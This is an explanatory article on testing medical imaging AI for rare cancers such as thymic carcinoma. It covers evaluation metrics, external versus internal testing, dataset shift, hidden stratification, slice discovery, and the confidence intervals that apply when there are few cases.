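# Collecting Scans of Rare Cancers from Many Hospitals and Scanners to Test Medical Imaging AI

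## What are testers collecting, and what do they measure?

Medical imaging AI is software that reads CT, MRI, X-ray and other scans and marks, names or outlines what it finds. Developers train it on scans from several hospitals. Testers then measure its performance on a test set, a collection of scans with known answers that were not used in training. They can often fill a test set for a common disease from archives they already hold. But those archives may contain only a handful of cases of a rare cancer, mostly from the same few scanners, so testers then have to gather new scans from other hospitals.

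Suppose a chest CT model finds 90% of tumours in its developer's own test, and a group of hospitals that supplied none of the training scans wants to use it. Their scanners come from several makers, and a few times a year one of their patients turns out to have thymic carcinoma, a cancer of the thymus, the small gland behind the breastbone. *Rising Threat*, a study of long-term trends in thymic tumours, reports that the incidence of thymic carcinoma averaged 0.733 cases per million people a year and had reached 1.132 by 2020. A group that sees three cases a year therefore serves roughly three million people, or takes referrals from elsewhere. The hospitals need to know whether the model will find those three tumours on their scanners, which the developer's test did not measure.

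*A clinically applicable and generalizable deep learning model for anterior mediastinal tumors*, a recent Japanese study, comes close to this case. Takemura, Miyake and colleagues (2026) collected 711 CT scans from 136 hospitals, each from a different patient with a proven tumour of the anterior mediastinum, the space in front of the heart where the thymus lies. They tested their model on 164 of the scans, from 121 hospitals that had contributed nothing to its development, and 71 of these patients had thymic carcinoma. Finding the 187 thymic carcinomas in the whole collection took 24 years of records at the National Cancer Center Hospital in Tokyo, a national referral centre, which is about eight a year.

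### Outputs and scores

Imaging models produce three main kinds of output. A detection model marks the location of each suspected lesion. A classification model gives a label or a score to a whole scan or to one lesion, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". A segmentation model outlines the tumour by labelling every voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) as tumour or not. Testers can convert one kind of output into another. Takemura and colleagues built a segmentation model, and to score it as a detector they grouped touching tumour voxels into lumps, discarded lumps of fewer than 10 voxels, and checked each remaining lump against the experts' outlines.

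Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 chest CT scans, 100 of which show a tumour, and gets these counts:

| | Model flags the scan | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No tumour | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model detects, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it leaves unflagged, 855 out of 900, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged scans that show a tumour, 90 out of 135, or 67%. If three of the 100 tumours were thymic carcinomas, all three could be among the ten the model missed, and the sensitivity would still be 90%.

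The table depends on a cut-off. Most classifiers give each scan a score, and someone has to choose the score above which the model flags a scan. A lower cut-off catches more tumours but causes more false alarms. AUC, the area under the curve that plots this trade-off, doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random disease-free one. Suppose two diseased scans score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The diseased scan scores higher in five of the six possible diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A model that guesses gets 0.5.

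The usual measure for outlines is the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It is twice the number of voxels that the model and the expert both marked, divided by the sum of their two voxel counts. If the expert marks 1,000 voxels, the model marks 900, and they share 800, the Dice score is 1,600/1,900, or 0.84. Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter. It divides the number of shared voxels by the number that either one marked, which gives 800/1,100, or 0.73, for the same outlines.

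The meaning of "sensitivity" depends on what the testers counted, so it helps to check. Takemura and colleagues report three values for one model on one test set. The model found an average of 82% of the tumour voxels per scan. It found 95% of the tumours when a hit required an IoU of at least 0.1, and 87% when the threshold was 0.5. The stricter threshold also raised false alarms from 0.51 to 0.61 per scan, because their matching rule counts a badly drawn outline of a real tumour as both a miss and a false alarm.

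All of these scores compare the model with a reference standard, the evidence that testers take as the right answer. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, a guide for radiology, ranks biopsy results above clinical observation for deciding whether a lung nodule is malignant, but says that biopsies are often missing. Outlines have no such laboratory proof. In the Japanese study, pathology confirmed each diagnosis, but a surgeon or a radiology technologist drew the outline and two senior radiologists reviewed it. The model's average Dice score of 0.82 therefore measures agreement with those readers. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) argue in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that a model trained on hand-drawn outlines learns to copy a particular way of drawing them, which may or may not follow the true anatomy.

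### Internal tests, external tests and slices

An internal test uses scans of different patients from the same hospitals as the training data, while an external test uses scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. Published studies confuse the two often enough that METRICS, a scoring tool for studies that extract measurements from scans, has a separate item for external testing. Its guidance, *Item #27*, describes two made-up studies that should fail. One trains on a hospital's patients from 2017 to 2020 and calls the same hospital's 2021 patients "external". The other pools 900 patients from three hospitals and splits them at random, so the training and test sets both include patients from every hospital. External testing has the second-highest weight of all METRICS items, nearly ten times the lowest.

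Castro and colleagues describe another weakness of internal tests. Developers tend to reuse the same test scans after each round of changes, so information about those scans gradually leaks into the model, and its score ends up higher than it would be on new scans.

"External" test scans come from hospitals that are new to the model, but they may come from a make of scanner it was trained on. The National Cancer Center Hospital scans its own patients on Canon machines, and 80 of the 164 external test scans also came from Canon machines. About half of the external scans therefore probably came from a make that was already in the training data.

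A slice is a subgroup of an existing test set that testers score separately. Takemura and colleagues sliced their test set by tumour size, tumour type and scanner make. The average Dice score was 0.86 for tumours over 8 cm and 0.77 for those under 5 cm, a difference that can't be seen in the overall score of 0.82. The five scores by scanner make need more caution, because their average weighted by number of scans is about 0.86 rather than 0.82, so at least one of the published numbers is probably wrong. Some slices are too small to be useful. The test set contains only one carcinoid tumour, and Takemura and colleagues accept that they cannot judge the model on such types. Testers also cannot slice by a property that nobody recorded, so poor performance on a subgroup can go unnoticed, a problem called hidden stratification.

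### Four ways in which new scans can differ

"Dataset shift" is a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. When testers are deciding what to collect, it helps to separate four sources of mismatch: the patients, the types of disease, the acquisition settings and the prevalence. Castro and colleagues offer a way to define these sources. They write Z for the patient's true anatomy, X for the image of it and Y for the label, and ask which part of the chain connecting them has changed.

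*Patients* can differ between the training and test data, which changes the range of anatomies, P(Z). Castro and colleagues give the example of a brain tumour model trained mostly on older patients. Younger patients have brains of different size and appearance, and a different mix of tumours. They consider this the mildest problem for outlining tasks, because a good model still works if its training scans covered the anatomies in the new population. There is no such guarantee for anatomies missing from the training data.

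*Disease types.* Thymic carcinoma made up 21% of the training scans in the Japanese study and 43% of the external test scans. The model uses only the label "tumour", so this difference changes how that label looks in the body, P(Z|Y). The nearest term in Castro and colleagues' scheme is manifestation shift, which they say nobody can correct without strong assumptions about the nature of the difference. (If the labels named each tumour type, the same change would count as a prevalence shift.) The extreme case is a type absent from the training data, such as the one carcinoid in the test set. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions a new disease that appears during a pandemic.

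*Acquisition settings.* The same anatomy gives a different image, P(X|Z), on a different machine or with a different protocol. For example, a model trained on MRI scans from a high-resolution 3 tesla scanner may be used in a clinic with an ordinary 1.5 tesla machine. *RadEdit* (2023), a paper on stress-testing imaging models, reports that resolution, contrast, patient positioning and the markings on the image all change with the equipment. A test set can vary in one setting and be uniform in another. The 164 Japanese test scans come from five makers' machines, but all have slices 5 mm thick, so they give no evidence about thinner slices.

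*Prevalence.* The share of scans that show the disease, P(Y), differs between a cancer centre and a screening programme. In the table above, one scan in ten shows a tumour. Suppose the same model is used in a programme where one scan in a hundred does, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Out of 10,000 scans, it finds 90 of 100 tumours and raises 495 false alarms. Its precision drops from 67% to 15%, although it is no worse at telling a tumour from healthy tissue.

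If only the prevalence differs, and testers know the new figure, they can calculate the consequences from a test they have already run, without new scans. They cannot do this for a tumour type or scanner that the test set lacks, so they need to collect scans for those cases. In practice, a change in prevalence is hard to tell from a change in the images, because both can alter a model's outputs in similar ways, but the two need different remedies. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that developers can often correct for a change in prevalence by rescaling the model's outputs, but only if nothing else has changed, and that the corrections that help with a new scanner fail when the prevalence has changed.

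Castro and colleagues list another source of mismatch in scans pooled from several hospitals. The hospitals may label the same image differently because their grading rules or their readers' experience differ.

### Which cancers are rare

In Europe, a cancer is considered rare if fewer than 6 people in 100,000 are diagnosed with it each year. This definition comes from RARECARE, a project that pooled data from cancer registries. Gatta, Capocaccia and colleagues (2017), in *Burden and centralised treatment in Europe of rare tumours*, applied this threshold to 198 cancers and found that together they accounted for 24% of all cancers diagnosed in the European Union from 2000 to 2007. The threshold is higher in the United States, where the National Cancer Institute's dictionary of cancer terms defines a *rare cancer* as one diagnosed in fewer than 15 people in 100,000 a year.

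Estimates of the combined share of rare cancers are similar. According to the American Cancer Society, about 20% of US cancer patients have a rare cancer under the European threshold. The National Cancer Institute's *Engaging patients, advocates, and researchers to improve the lives of young people* puts the share at about a quarter of all cases but gives no threshold. However, a particular cancer can be rare under one definition and common under another. The American dictionary gives stomach cancer as an example of a rare cancer, whereas Gatta and colleagues count it as common, at 17 cases per 100,000 Europeans a year. A collection that advertises "rare cancers" should therefore name its threshold and region.

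Thymic tumours are rare by either standard. Gatta and colleagues put cancers of the thymus at 0.18 per 100,000, about a thirtieth of the European limit, and estimated 905 new cases in 2013 across the 28 countries then in the EU. Rarity also depends on how finely a cancer is divided into types. Lung cancer as a whole is common, but large-cell carcinoma of the lung is on the European list of rare cancers, at 3.8 per 100,000. A test set labelled only "lung cancer" may therefore include uncounted cases of a rare cancer.

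### Estimating an average and probing for failures

Some testers collect scans to estimate how well the model will do on average in a given group of hospitals, while others want to find out where it fails.

An estimate needs a sample that resembles the hospitals' real workload, such as every chest CT from a given period, with tumours and healthy chests in their natural proportions. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* advises keeping the natural prevalence whenever the aim is to judge real-world use, but acknowledges that such a sample must be very large to include enough cases of a rare disease. If thymic carcinoma makes up 2% of the tumours, a sample with 200 tumours will contain about four cases, and missing one of them lowers the measured sensitivity for that cancer by 25 percentage points.

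In probing, the tester deliberately collects unusual cases, asking hospitals for every thymic carcinoma in their archives, or for the smallest tumours and scans from the least common scanners. The resulting set looks nothing like a normal week in radiology, and the average score on it means little because it depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a model finds 95% of common tumours and 50% of thymic carcinomas. Its overall sensitivity is 94% when thymic carcinomas make up their natural 2% of tumours, but 72.5% when they make up half. The useful result from the enriched set is the 50% sensitivity for thymic carcinomas.

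The guide illustrates probing with a model that detects fractures on X-rays and did very well in an external test. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then audited its errors and found an unexpectedly high error rate in unusual cases such as Paget's disease, a disorder that deforms bone. They also found that the model's operating point, the balance between missed fractures and false alarms at the chosen cut-off, had shifted considerably at the new site. An AUC cannot reveal such a shift because it does not depend on the chosen cut-off.

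The Japanese test set is better suited to probing than to estimation. It includes 71 thymic carcinomas, enough to report a separate detection rate for that cancer. The model found 93% of them at the looser IoU threshold, compared with 97% of thymomas, which are more common and usually less aggressive tumours of the thymus. But every patient in the set had a tumour, so it can't be used to measure specificity. Takemura and colleagues suggest that the model would suit cancer screening, where very few people have these tumours, but they counted false alarms only in patients who had one.

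## Why is it not enough to slice the scans already held?

Slicing, or scoring the model separately on one tumour type, may not work for a rare cancer. The test set may contain no cases of the cancer, or too few for a useful score. It may contain cases that nobody labelled as that cancer, so testers can't pick them out. If every case comes from one hospital or one scanner, testers can't tell whether a poor score is due to the cancer or to the equipment. Slicing is still the natural thing to try before asking other hospitals for scans, because testers already have the images and the model's outputs and need little more than a filter.

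### Slices with no cases, or only a few

Testers can't score a slice that has no cases, and the overall score doesn't show that the slice is empty. Empty slices become more common when testers combine properties. For example, if a test set has three scans of thymic carcinoma and covers five makes of scanner, slicing by both cancer and scanner make leaves at least two of the five thymic carcinoma slices empty.

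Suppose the test set has 500 cancers, and only those three are of the rare type. Missing all three would lower the model's overall sensitivity by 3/500, or 0.6 percentage points. At a sensitivity of around 90%, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, so nobody would notice the difference.

Scoring the three cases separately doesn't help much. If the model finds all three, its measured sensitivity is 100%, but a model that finds only half of such tumours would also get all three right one time in eight. A 95% confidence interval shows how little the result rules out. To find the lower end, testers look for the true sensitivity at which a perfect result would be a 2.5% fluke. A model with sensitivity *p* finds all *n* cases with probability *p*ⁿ, if the cases are independent. Setting *p*ⁿ = 0.025 gives

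lower bound = 0.025^(1/*n*)

For three cases this is 0.29, so the exact interval runs from 29% to 100%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the corresponding upper limit for small drug trials, which is 1 − α^(1/*n*) for the true rate of a side effect that none of *n* patients has. Here α is the accepted chance of error. Treating a missed tumour as the side effect and setting α to 0.025 gives the bound above.

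If the model misses none of *n* cases, the upper limit for its true miss rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. It comes from the same equation with 5% in place of 2.5%, so (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *m* is the miss rate. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m* when *m* is small, *m* ≈ 3/*n*. The rule is common in drug safety, where it dates back to at least 1975, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts it to samples of more than 30.

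| Cases, all found | Exact 95% interval for sensitivity | Lower limit by the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% | none |
| 3 | 29% to 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% | 70% |
| 30 | 88% to 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 97% |

The rule gives slightly higher limits because it puts the whole 5% error at one end of the interval. With three cases, we can conclude from it only that the miss rate is below 100%.

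Imperfect results on three cases are just as imprecise. If the model finds two of the three, the exact confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 9% to 99%. If it finds none, the interval runs from 0% to 71%. Both the best and worst possible results are therefore compatible with a true sensitivity of 50%. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI for cancer pathology, recommends publishing a confidence interval with every subgroup's sensitivity and specificity. This stops a reader from taking "100% of thymic carcinomas" at face value. Carter and Woolson repeat an older warning that a diagnostic test with no false negatives in a small sample can create unreasonable optimism.

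The formula also assumes that *n* counts independent patients, so thirty images from three patients should count as much closer to three cases than to thirty. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, a study of rare neurological diseases, shows how this assumption can fail. The model made no errors on the internal test images, but the dataset had no patient identifiers, so neighbouring images from one patient's examination could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

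In the example, the rare type makes up 0.6% of cancers, so a test set with the same mix would need 5,000 cancers to include 30 of the rare type.

### Cases that nobody labelled

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* requires a test set to include the data that identify each subset. Many archives don't meet this requirement, because the tumour type appears only in a pathology report or isn't recorded at all.

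Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) introduced the term hidden stratification in a short paper, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, which Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) expanded under the same title. Epidemiologists already knew the basic idea, that a diagnostic test can perform differently in different groups of patients, and called it a spectrum effect. The papers added experiments on imaging models.

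One experiment used a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and had a near-perfect AUC of 0.994. A radiologist labelled the fractures by location and by how visible they were, and the researchers scored each group separately. Sensitivity was 0.981 overall but 0.911 for cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 0.900 for subtle ones. These drops in sensitivity were statistically significant, but the AUCs for these groups did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so a tester who compared only AUCs would have missed the problem.

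The 643 fractures included 81 cervical and 38 subtle ones. The published sensitivity for subtle fractures doesn't match a whole number out of 38, but 34 is the closest. If the model did find 34, the exact 95% confidence interval is 75% to 97%, which excludes the model's overall sensitivity of 98%. With only three subtle fractures, the test could not have detected the same weakness.

The most worrying result concerned pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Doctors had already found and treated the patients with drains, so the model did worse on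 the untreated patients, who had the most to gain from it.

Rarity is only one possible cause. To isolate its effect, the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data of CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs sorted into 20 broad classes with five types in each. Accuracy fell by 4 points for the class of marine mammals as a whole, but by 14 points for dolphins. How visible an abnormality is can matter more than how rare it is. In a set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", metal implants made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the model did better on them (AUC 0.98) than on abnormalities in general (0.91). It did worst on degenerative joint disease (0.76), which is often subtle and often mislabelled as normal, even though this was the most common of the three abnormalities the researchers scored.

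None of these experiments measured performance on a rare cancer. The paper opens with a hypothetical example of a model that detects cancer well overall but consistently misses a rare, aggressive type. A tester can't assume that a model will fail on thymic carcinoma just because the cancer is rare. The Japanese model found thymic carcinomas almost as often as thymomas.

### Three ways to look for hidden groups

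Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three methods, all of which use scans that testers already hold.

In *schema completion*, experts decide in advance which subgroups matter and label them in the test set. The hip fracture result came from this method. A professional body could standardise the list so every developer reports on the same tumour types. But the list includes only the subgroups its writers thought of. It can also become outdated when a new treatment changes how patients look on a scan, and labelling every possible subgroup would take far too long.

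In *error auditing*, a radiologist looks through the model's false positives and false negatives for something they have in common. An audit revealed the chest drain problem when the radiologist noticed that pneumothoraces without drains were unusually common among the missed cases. The radiologist then labelled the drains so that the researchers could score the model on cases with and without them. An audit needs less labelling and no list of suspected subgroups, but it depends on someone noticing the pattern. That can be difficult with a rare subgroup, which may contribute only a couple of errors. The researchers are particularly concerned about rare groups with high error rates.

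The third method, *clustering*, uses an algorithm for the first search. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before it makes a prediction. The researchers grouped images with similar lists with k-means, a standard technique, and looked for pairs of clusters with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so the algorithm roughly recovered the split that the radiologist had noticed. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where images with metal implants made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, even though the model performed clearly differently on images with implants.

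This version of clustering could not have isolated a rare cancer, because the researchers considered only clusters with more than 100 cases. Three thymic carcinomas would make up less than 3% of such a cluster, so even if the model missed all three, the cluster's error rate would rise by less than three percentage points. Lowering the limit would include smaller groups, but their error rates would have the wide intervals shown in the table above.

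### Automatic slice discovery

Newer algorithms are better at finding groups, but they still need plenty of cases. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used 223,228 chest X-rays to study a model that recognises an enlarged heart. It adapted DOMINO, a slice discovery method from 2022. A separate, general-purpose image model converts each X-ray into a list of numbers. The algorithm then groups X-rays that look alike and get similar predictions from the model under test, without anyone having to name the groups beforehand.

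The algorithm sorted the 22,281 test images into 15 groups. The model's sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across these groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across groups that the researchers defined from recorded data such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray. The sorting method accounts for part of the wider range. Because the algorithm also sorts by prediction, it tends to group together images that the model labels positive, and such a group necessarily has high sensitivity and low specificity. In the most extreme group, sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity 0.02. The wider range is therefore weaker evidence of hidden medical subgroups than it appears.

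People also need to understand what sets a discovered group apart before they can fully act on it. Bissoto and colleagues had unusually rich records and could link many groups to features such as body weight, pacemakers or the direction of the X-ray beam. They could not explain others, including two groups that had similar recorded characteristics but differed by 24 points in sensitivity. They suggest that specialists examine such images for a shared, unrecorded feature, and that hospitals refer similar patients for human review in the meantime.

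Testing these algorithms is difficult because nobody knows the true hidden groups. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), the conference paper behind this study, proposes adding artificial marks to X-rays so that the true groups are known. Bissoto and colleagues added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and the algorithm separated all four combinations of marks. But this was an easy case, because they had made the marks strongly predictive of disease in the training images.

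Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, gave the algorithm radiology reports and scan records as well as images. Bhatia is the founder and a director of Aival, an AI-testing company. The researchers deliberately built weaknesses into chest X-ray models and checked whether the algorithm found them. In one experiment, side-view X-rays made up 2% of the training images with an enlarged heart. Of the ten images most typical of the discovered slice, on average 62% belonged to the weakened group when the algorithm used images alone, and 91% when it used scan records alone, which include the view. Without slice discovery, the weakened group accounted for 30% of all errors.

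This result may not hold for rare cancers, because the group was rare only in the training data. Liu and colleagues made it 20% of every test set, or 60 of 300 images. When they planted wrong labels instead, more than half of the runs using only scan records found no valid slice, even with 60 affected images. They attributed this partly to the algorithm's bias toward larger clusters. Results improved when they raised the share of affected images to 30%. For a tester with three thymic carcinomas among 500 cancers, the rare cancer's share is 0.6%.

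Liu and colleagues also searched the reports for words that were more common when the image had been misclassified. In one experiment the word "portable" stood out, which pointed to X-rays taken from the front with a mobile machine, the group they had weakened. A similar search could find the name of a rare tumour if the reports mention it and there are enough errors for the word to stand out.

The smallest group discovered in Bissoto and colleagues' study had 223 images. Slice discovery can't create a group out of a handful of scans, so at this scale it suits common problems that nobody thought to label, such as a type of medical device or an unusual patient position.

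### Cases from a single hospital or scanner

Suppose the three thymic carcinomas are correctly labelled but all come from one specialist centre, whose make of scanner appears nowhere else in the test set. If the model misses all three, it may be because either the tumours or the scanner's images were unfamiliar.

If the centre also supplied 100 common tumours and the model found 95 of them, the scanner alone probably doesn't explain why it missed the rare ones. If the centre supplied only rare cases, the test set has no common tumours from that centre to compare them with, and a statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of the scanner from the effect of the tumour type. Even a comparison with common tumours can't rule out that the model fails only when an unfamiliar tumour appears on an unfamiliar scanner.

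A good score on scans already held can also mislead, because those scans often come from the same hospitals as the training scans. If nearly every training scan from the specialist centre showed a tumour, a model could score well by recognising the centre's images rather than the disease. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that used such incidental information. The chest drain is a similar cue, since it accompanies the disease but is not part of it.

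Testers can separate the effects of related characteristics when the scans include the relevant combinations. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, considered several patient and image characteristics together because they are interrelated. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, was still associated with missed abnormalities after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Density and race had no significant association with misses. Such an analysis needs patients with distortion across different densities, races and ages. Testers would likewise need scans of rare and common tumours from several scanners, which they can request when they design a new collection.

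A cheaper check is to alter the existing images. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, a program that simulates changes in equipment and image quality for less than $0.50 per audit. In photographs of skin lesions, modest changes in brightness lowered a model's sensitivity for melanoma from 0.59 to 0.47. A tester could use this approach to see whether a change in image quality alone makes a model miss tumours, but it adds no new rare tumours.

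### When slicing is enough

Slicing takes much less work than collecting new scans. To measure the effect of chest drains, one radiologist added labels to images already in the test set, so no hospital had to search its archive or send a scan. Two of the researchers behind that work, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, argue on The Health Care Blog that looking for hidden groups could make regulation more effective without dramatically increasing the burden on developers.

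Slicing existing scans can also produce reassuring results. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial chest X-ray model for the weakness that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found. They reanalysed 2,557 examinations from an earlier study. Three specialist radiologists had labelled these examinations for pneumothorax, drains and other features. For simple pneumothorax, the less dangerous form, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. They had decided beforehand that a drop of more than 0.05 would matter clinically, and they ruled out a drop that large in every subgroup they tested.

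The model's developer, Annalise.ai, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were its employees or on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner was one of the two who were not. The test scans came from the same population as the training scans, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform at new hospitals. The researchers also compared each subgroup with the full test set, including that subgroup, which makes differences look smaller. Still, a drop as large as the one in the earlier chest drain experiment, from 0.87 to 0.77, would have exceeded their limit. Seah and colleagues credit the result to the model's training on 124 separately labelled findings, including drains. The largest drop, 0.013, was in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup feature not labelled in training. They describe this as circumstantial evidence for detailed labelling, but mention that a pneumothorax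 is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

The study worked because the subgroups were easy to name and contained enough patients. There were 65 simple pneumothoraces without a drain. The researchers are more cautious about tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form, because the test set had only 49 cases.

Even a very small slice can sometimes be enough when the result is bad. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% for thymic carcinoma would miss three out of three cases only once in a thousand times. A tester who planned to check that cancer and sees three misses has good reason to hold the model back without collecting more scans, although the scanner may be the cause. A tester who checks many slices has to be more careful, because across 50 independent slices of three cases each, a model with 90% sensitivity has about a 5% chance of missing every case in at least one slice.

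A slice can show that a model works only if it has enough correctly labelled cases from hospitals and scanners like those where the model will be used. The 71 thymic carcinomas in the Japanese test set come close to meeting these requirements. A detection rate of 93% corresponds to 66 of the 71, with an exact confidence interval of 84% to 98%. That slice may be enough for a hospital that has similar patients and scanners and also reads CT images 5 mm thick. A hospital that uses 1 mm images would need new cases, because the set has none at that thickness.

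## How much accuracy do models lose on unseen hospitals, scanners and populations?

Most published imaging models score lower at hospitals that supplied none of their training scans. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021, covering 86 algorithms with both internal and external results. Seventy of the algorithms (81%) did worse on the external data. Forty-two dropped by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the review's threshold for a modest drop, and 21 of those dropped by at least 0.10, its threshold for a substantial one.

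AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives the measure as AUC and reports the rest of the breakdown as percentages. Those percentages correspond to 40 algorithms whose AUC changed by less than 0.05 in either direction, three that gained between 0.05 and 0.10, and one that gained more. A "modest" drop can still matter a great deal. Given one healthy and one diseased scan, a model with an AUC of 0.95 ranks the healthy scan higher in 5% of pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.90 does so in 10%.

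Chance probably explains some of the changes, because the external datasets were significantly smaller than the development datasets. Suppose a model finds 450 of 500 cancers in its internal test and 40 of 50 in an external one. Its sensitivity has dropped by 10 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, so there may be no real loss. However, chance should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, and in the review 42 algorithms lost at least 0.05 while only four gained that much.

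Part of the drop may also come from internal scores that were too high because developers reused the same test scans, a problem Castro and colleagues described. If so, the model would also score lower on new scans from the developer's own hospital. For a hospital deciding whether to use a model, the external score therefore matters more than the size of the drop.

Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics associated with larger or smaller losses and found none. Neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions that contributed to it had a statistically significant effect, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. They could have missed a real effect, since the 86 algorithms covered very different diseases and body parts. But the result gives testers no reason to skip an external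 test just because a developer trained on many hospitals.

Higher scores on external data also need checking. The largest gain was on a public set of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. Yu and colleagues also warn that text or markers in an image can give away the diagnosis.

### Six newer studies

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies published between January 2022 and June 2025. They screened 318 titles and abstracts and rejected 211 because the researchers had not tested their model externally. Only six studies met all their criteria.

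| Task | Internal result | External result |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or normal, chest CT | AUC 0.91, sensitivity 87.9%, specificity 87.2% | AUC 0.90, sensitivity 83.4%, specificity 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | AUC 0.95, sensitivity 96%, specificity 68% | AUC 0.91, sensitivity 95%, specificity 67% |
| Bone metastases, CT | Accuracy 92.3% | Accuracy 91.1% |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions, brain MRI | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.933 |
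| Nasopharynx, MRI | AUC 0.92, sensitivity 79.5%, specificity 91% | AUC 0.88, sensitivity 74.3%, specificity 92.8% |
| Neck fractures, CT | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 94% | Sensitivity 86%, specificity 70% |

The median drop in AUC was about 0.03, which looks smaller than the losses in the older review. But only four of the six studies reported an AUC in both tests, and none of those four models had a substantial drop. If 24% of all models still had one, as in the 2022 review, four models picked at random would include none with a substantial drop about a third of the time (0.76⁴ = 0.33). By the formula from the previous section, the true share could be as high as 60%. The six studies therefore can't show whether newer models lose less accuracy on unseen data than older ones.

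The table in Suleman and colleagues' review doesn't support their conclusion that specificity generally falls the most. Of the four studies that reported specificity, two found a higher value on external data, one found a drop of one point, and the neck fracture study found a drop of 24 points. The conclusion rests on that last study alone. Errors in the review are another reason for caution. The table lists the nasopharynx study's task as detecting prostate cancer, and the text gives the lowest internal AUC as 0.76, although the lowest in the table is 0.91.

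The multiple sclerosis result depended on artificial lesions that the developers had added to the training images. Without them, the external AUC was 0.836.

### A rare cancer of the liver

Intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver, reached a US incidence of 1.18 per 100,000 people in 2020, well below the European and American thresholds for a rare cancer. *Radiomics for Detection and Differentiation of Intrahepatic Cholangiocarcinoma* (Alidina, Banani and colleagues, 2026) pooled 20 studies of models that distinguish this cancer from other liver lesions on CT, MRI or ultrasound. Overall sensitivity was 0.77 and specificity was 0.88.

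They compared internal and external results in two ways, by the dataset each score came from and by the study's type of validation. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Grouping | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By dataset: local test set | 9 | 0.77 (0.59–0.88) | 0.87 (0.68–0.95) |
| By dataset: validation set | 6 | 0.82 (0.66–0.93) | 0.87 (0.74–0.95) |
| By dataset: dedicated external test set | 5 | 0.72 (0.59–0.82) | 0.78 (0.69–0.85) |
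| By validation: internal | 12 | 0.81 (0.67–0.89) | 0.84 (0.71–0.92) |
| By validation: external | 8 | 0.76 (0.65–0.85) | 0.92 (0.77–0.97) |

Sensitivity is 5 points lower on external data in both analyses, the first of which uses local test sets for comparison. If that difference is real, a model would miss five more cancers in every 100 at a new hospital. Specificity is 9 points lower externally in the first analysis but 8 points higher in the second, so it's unclear from the review whether false alarms become more common.

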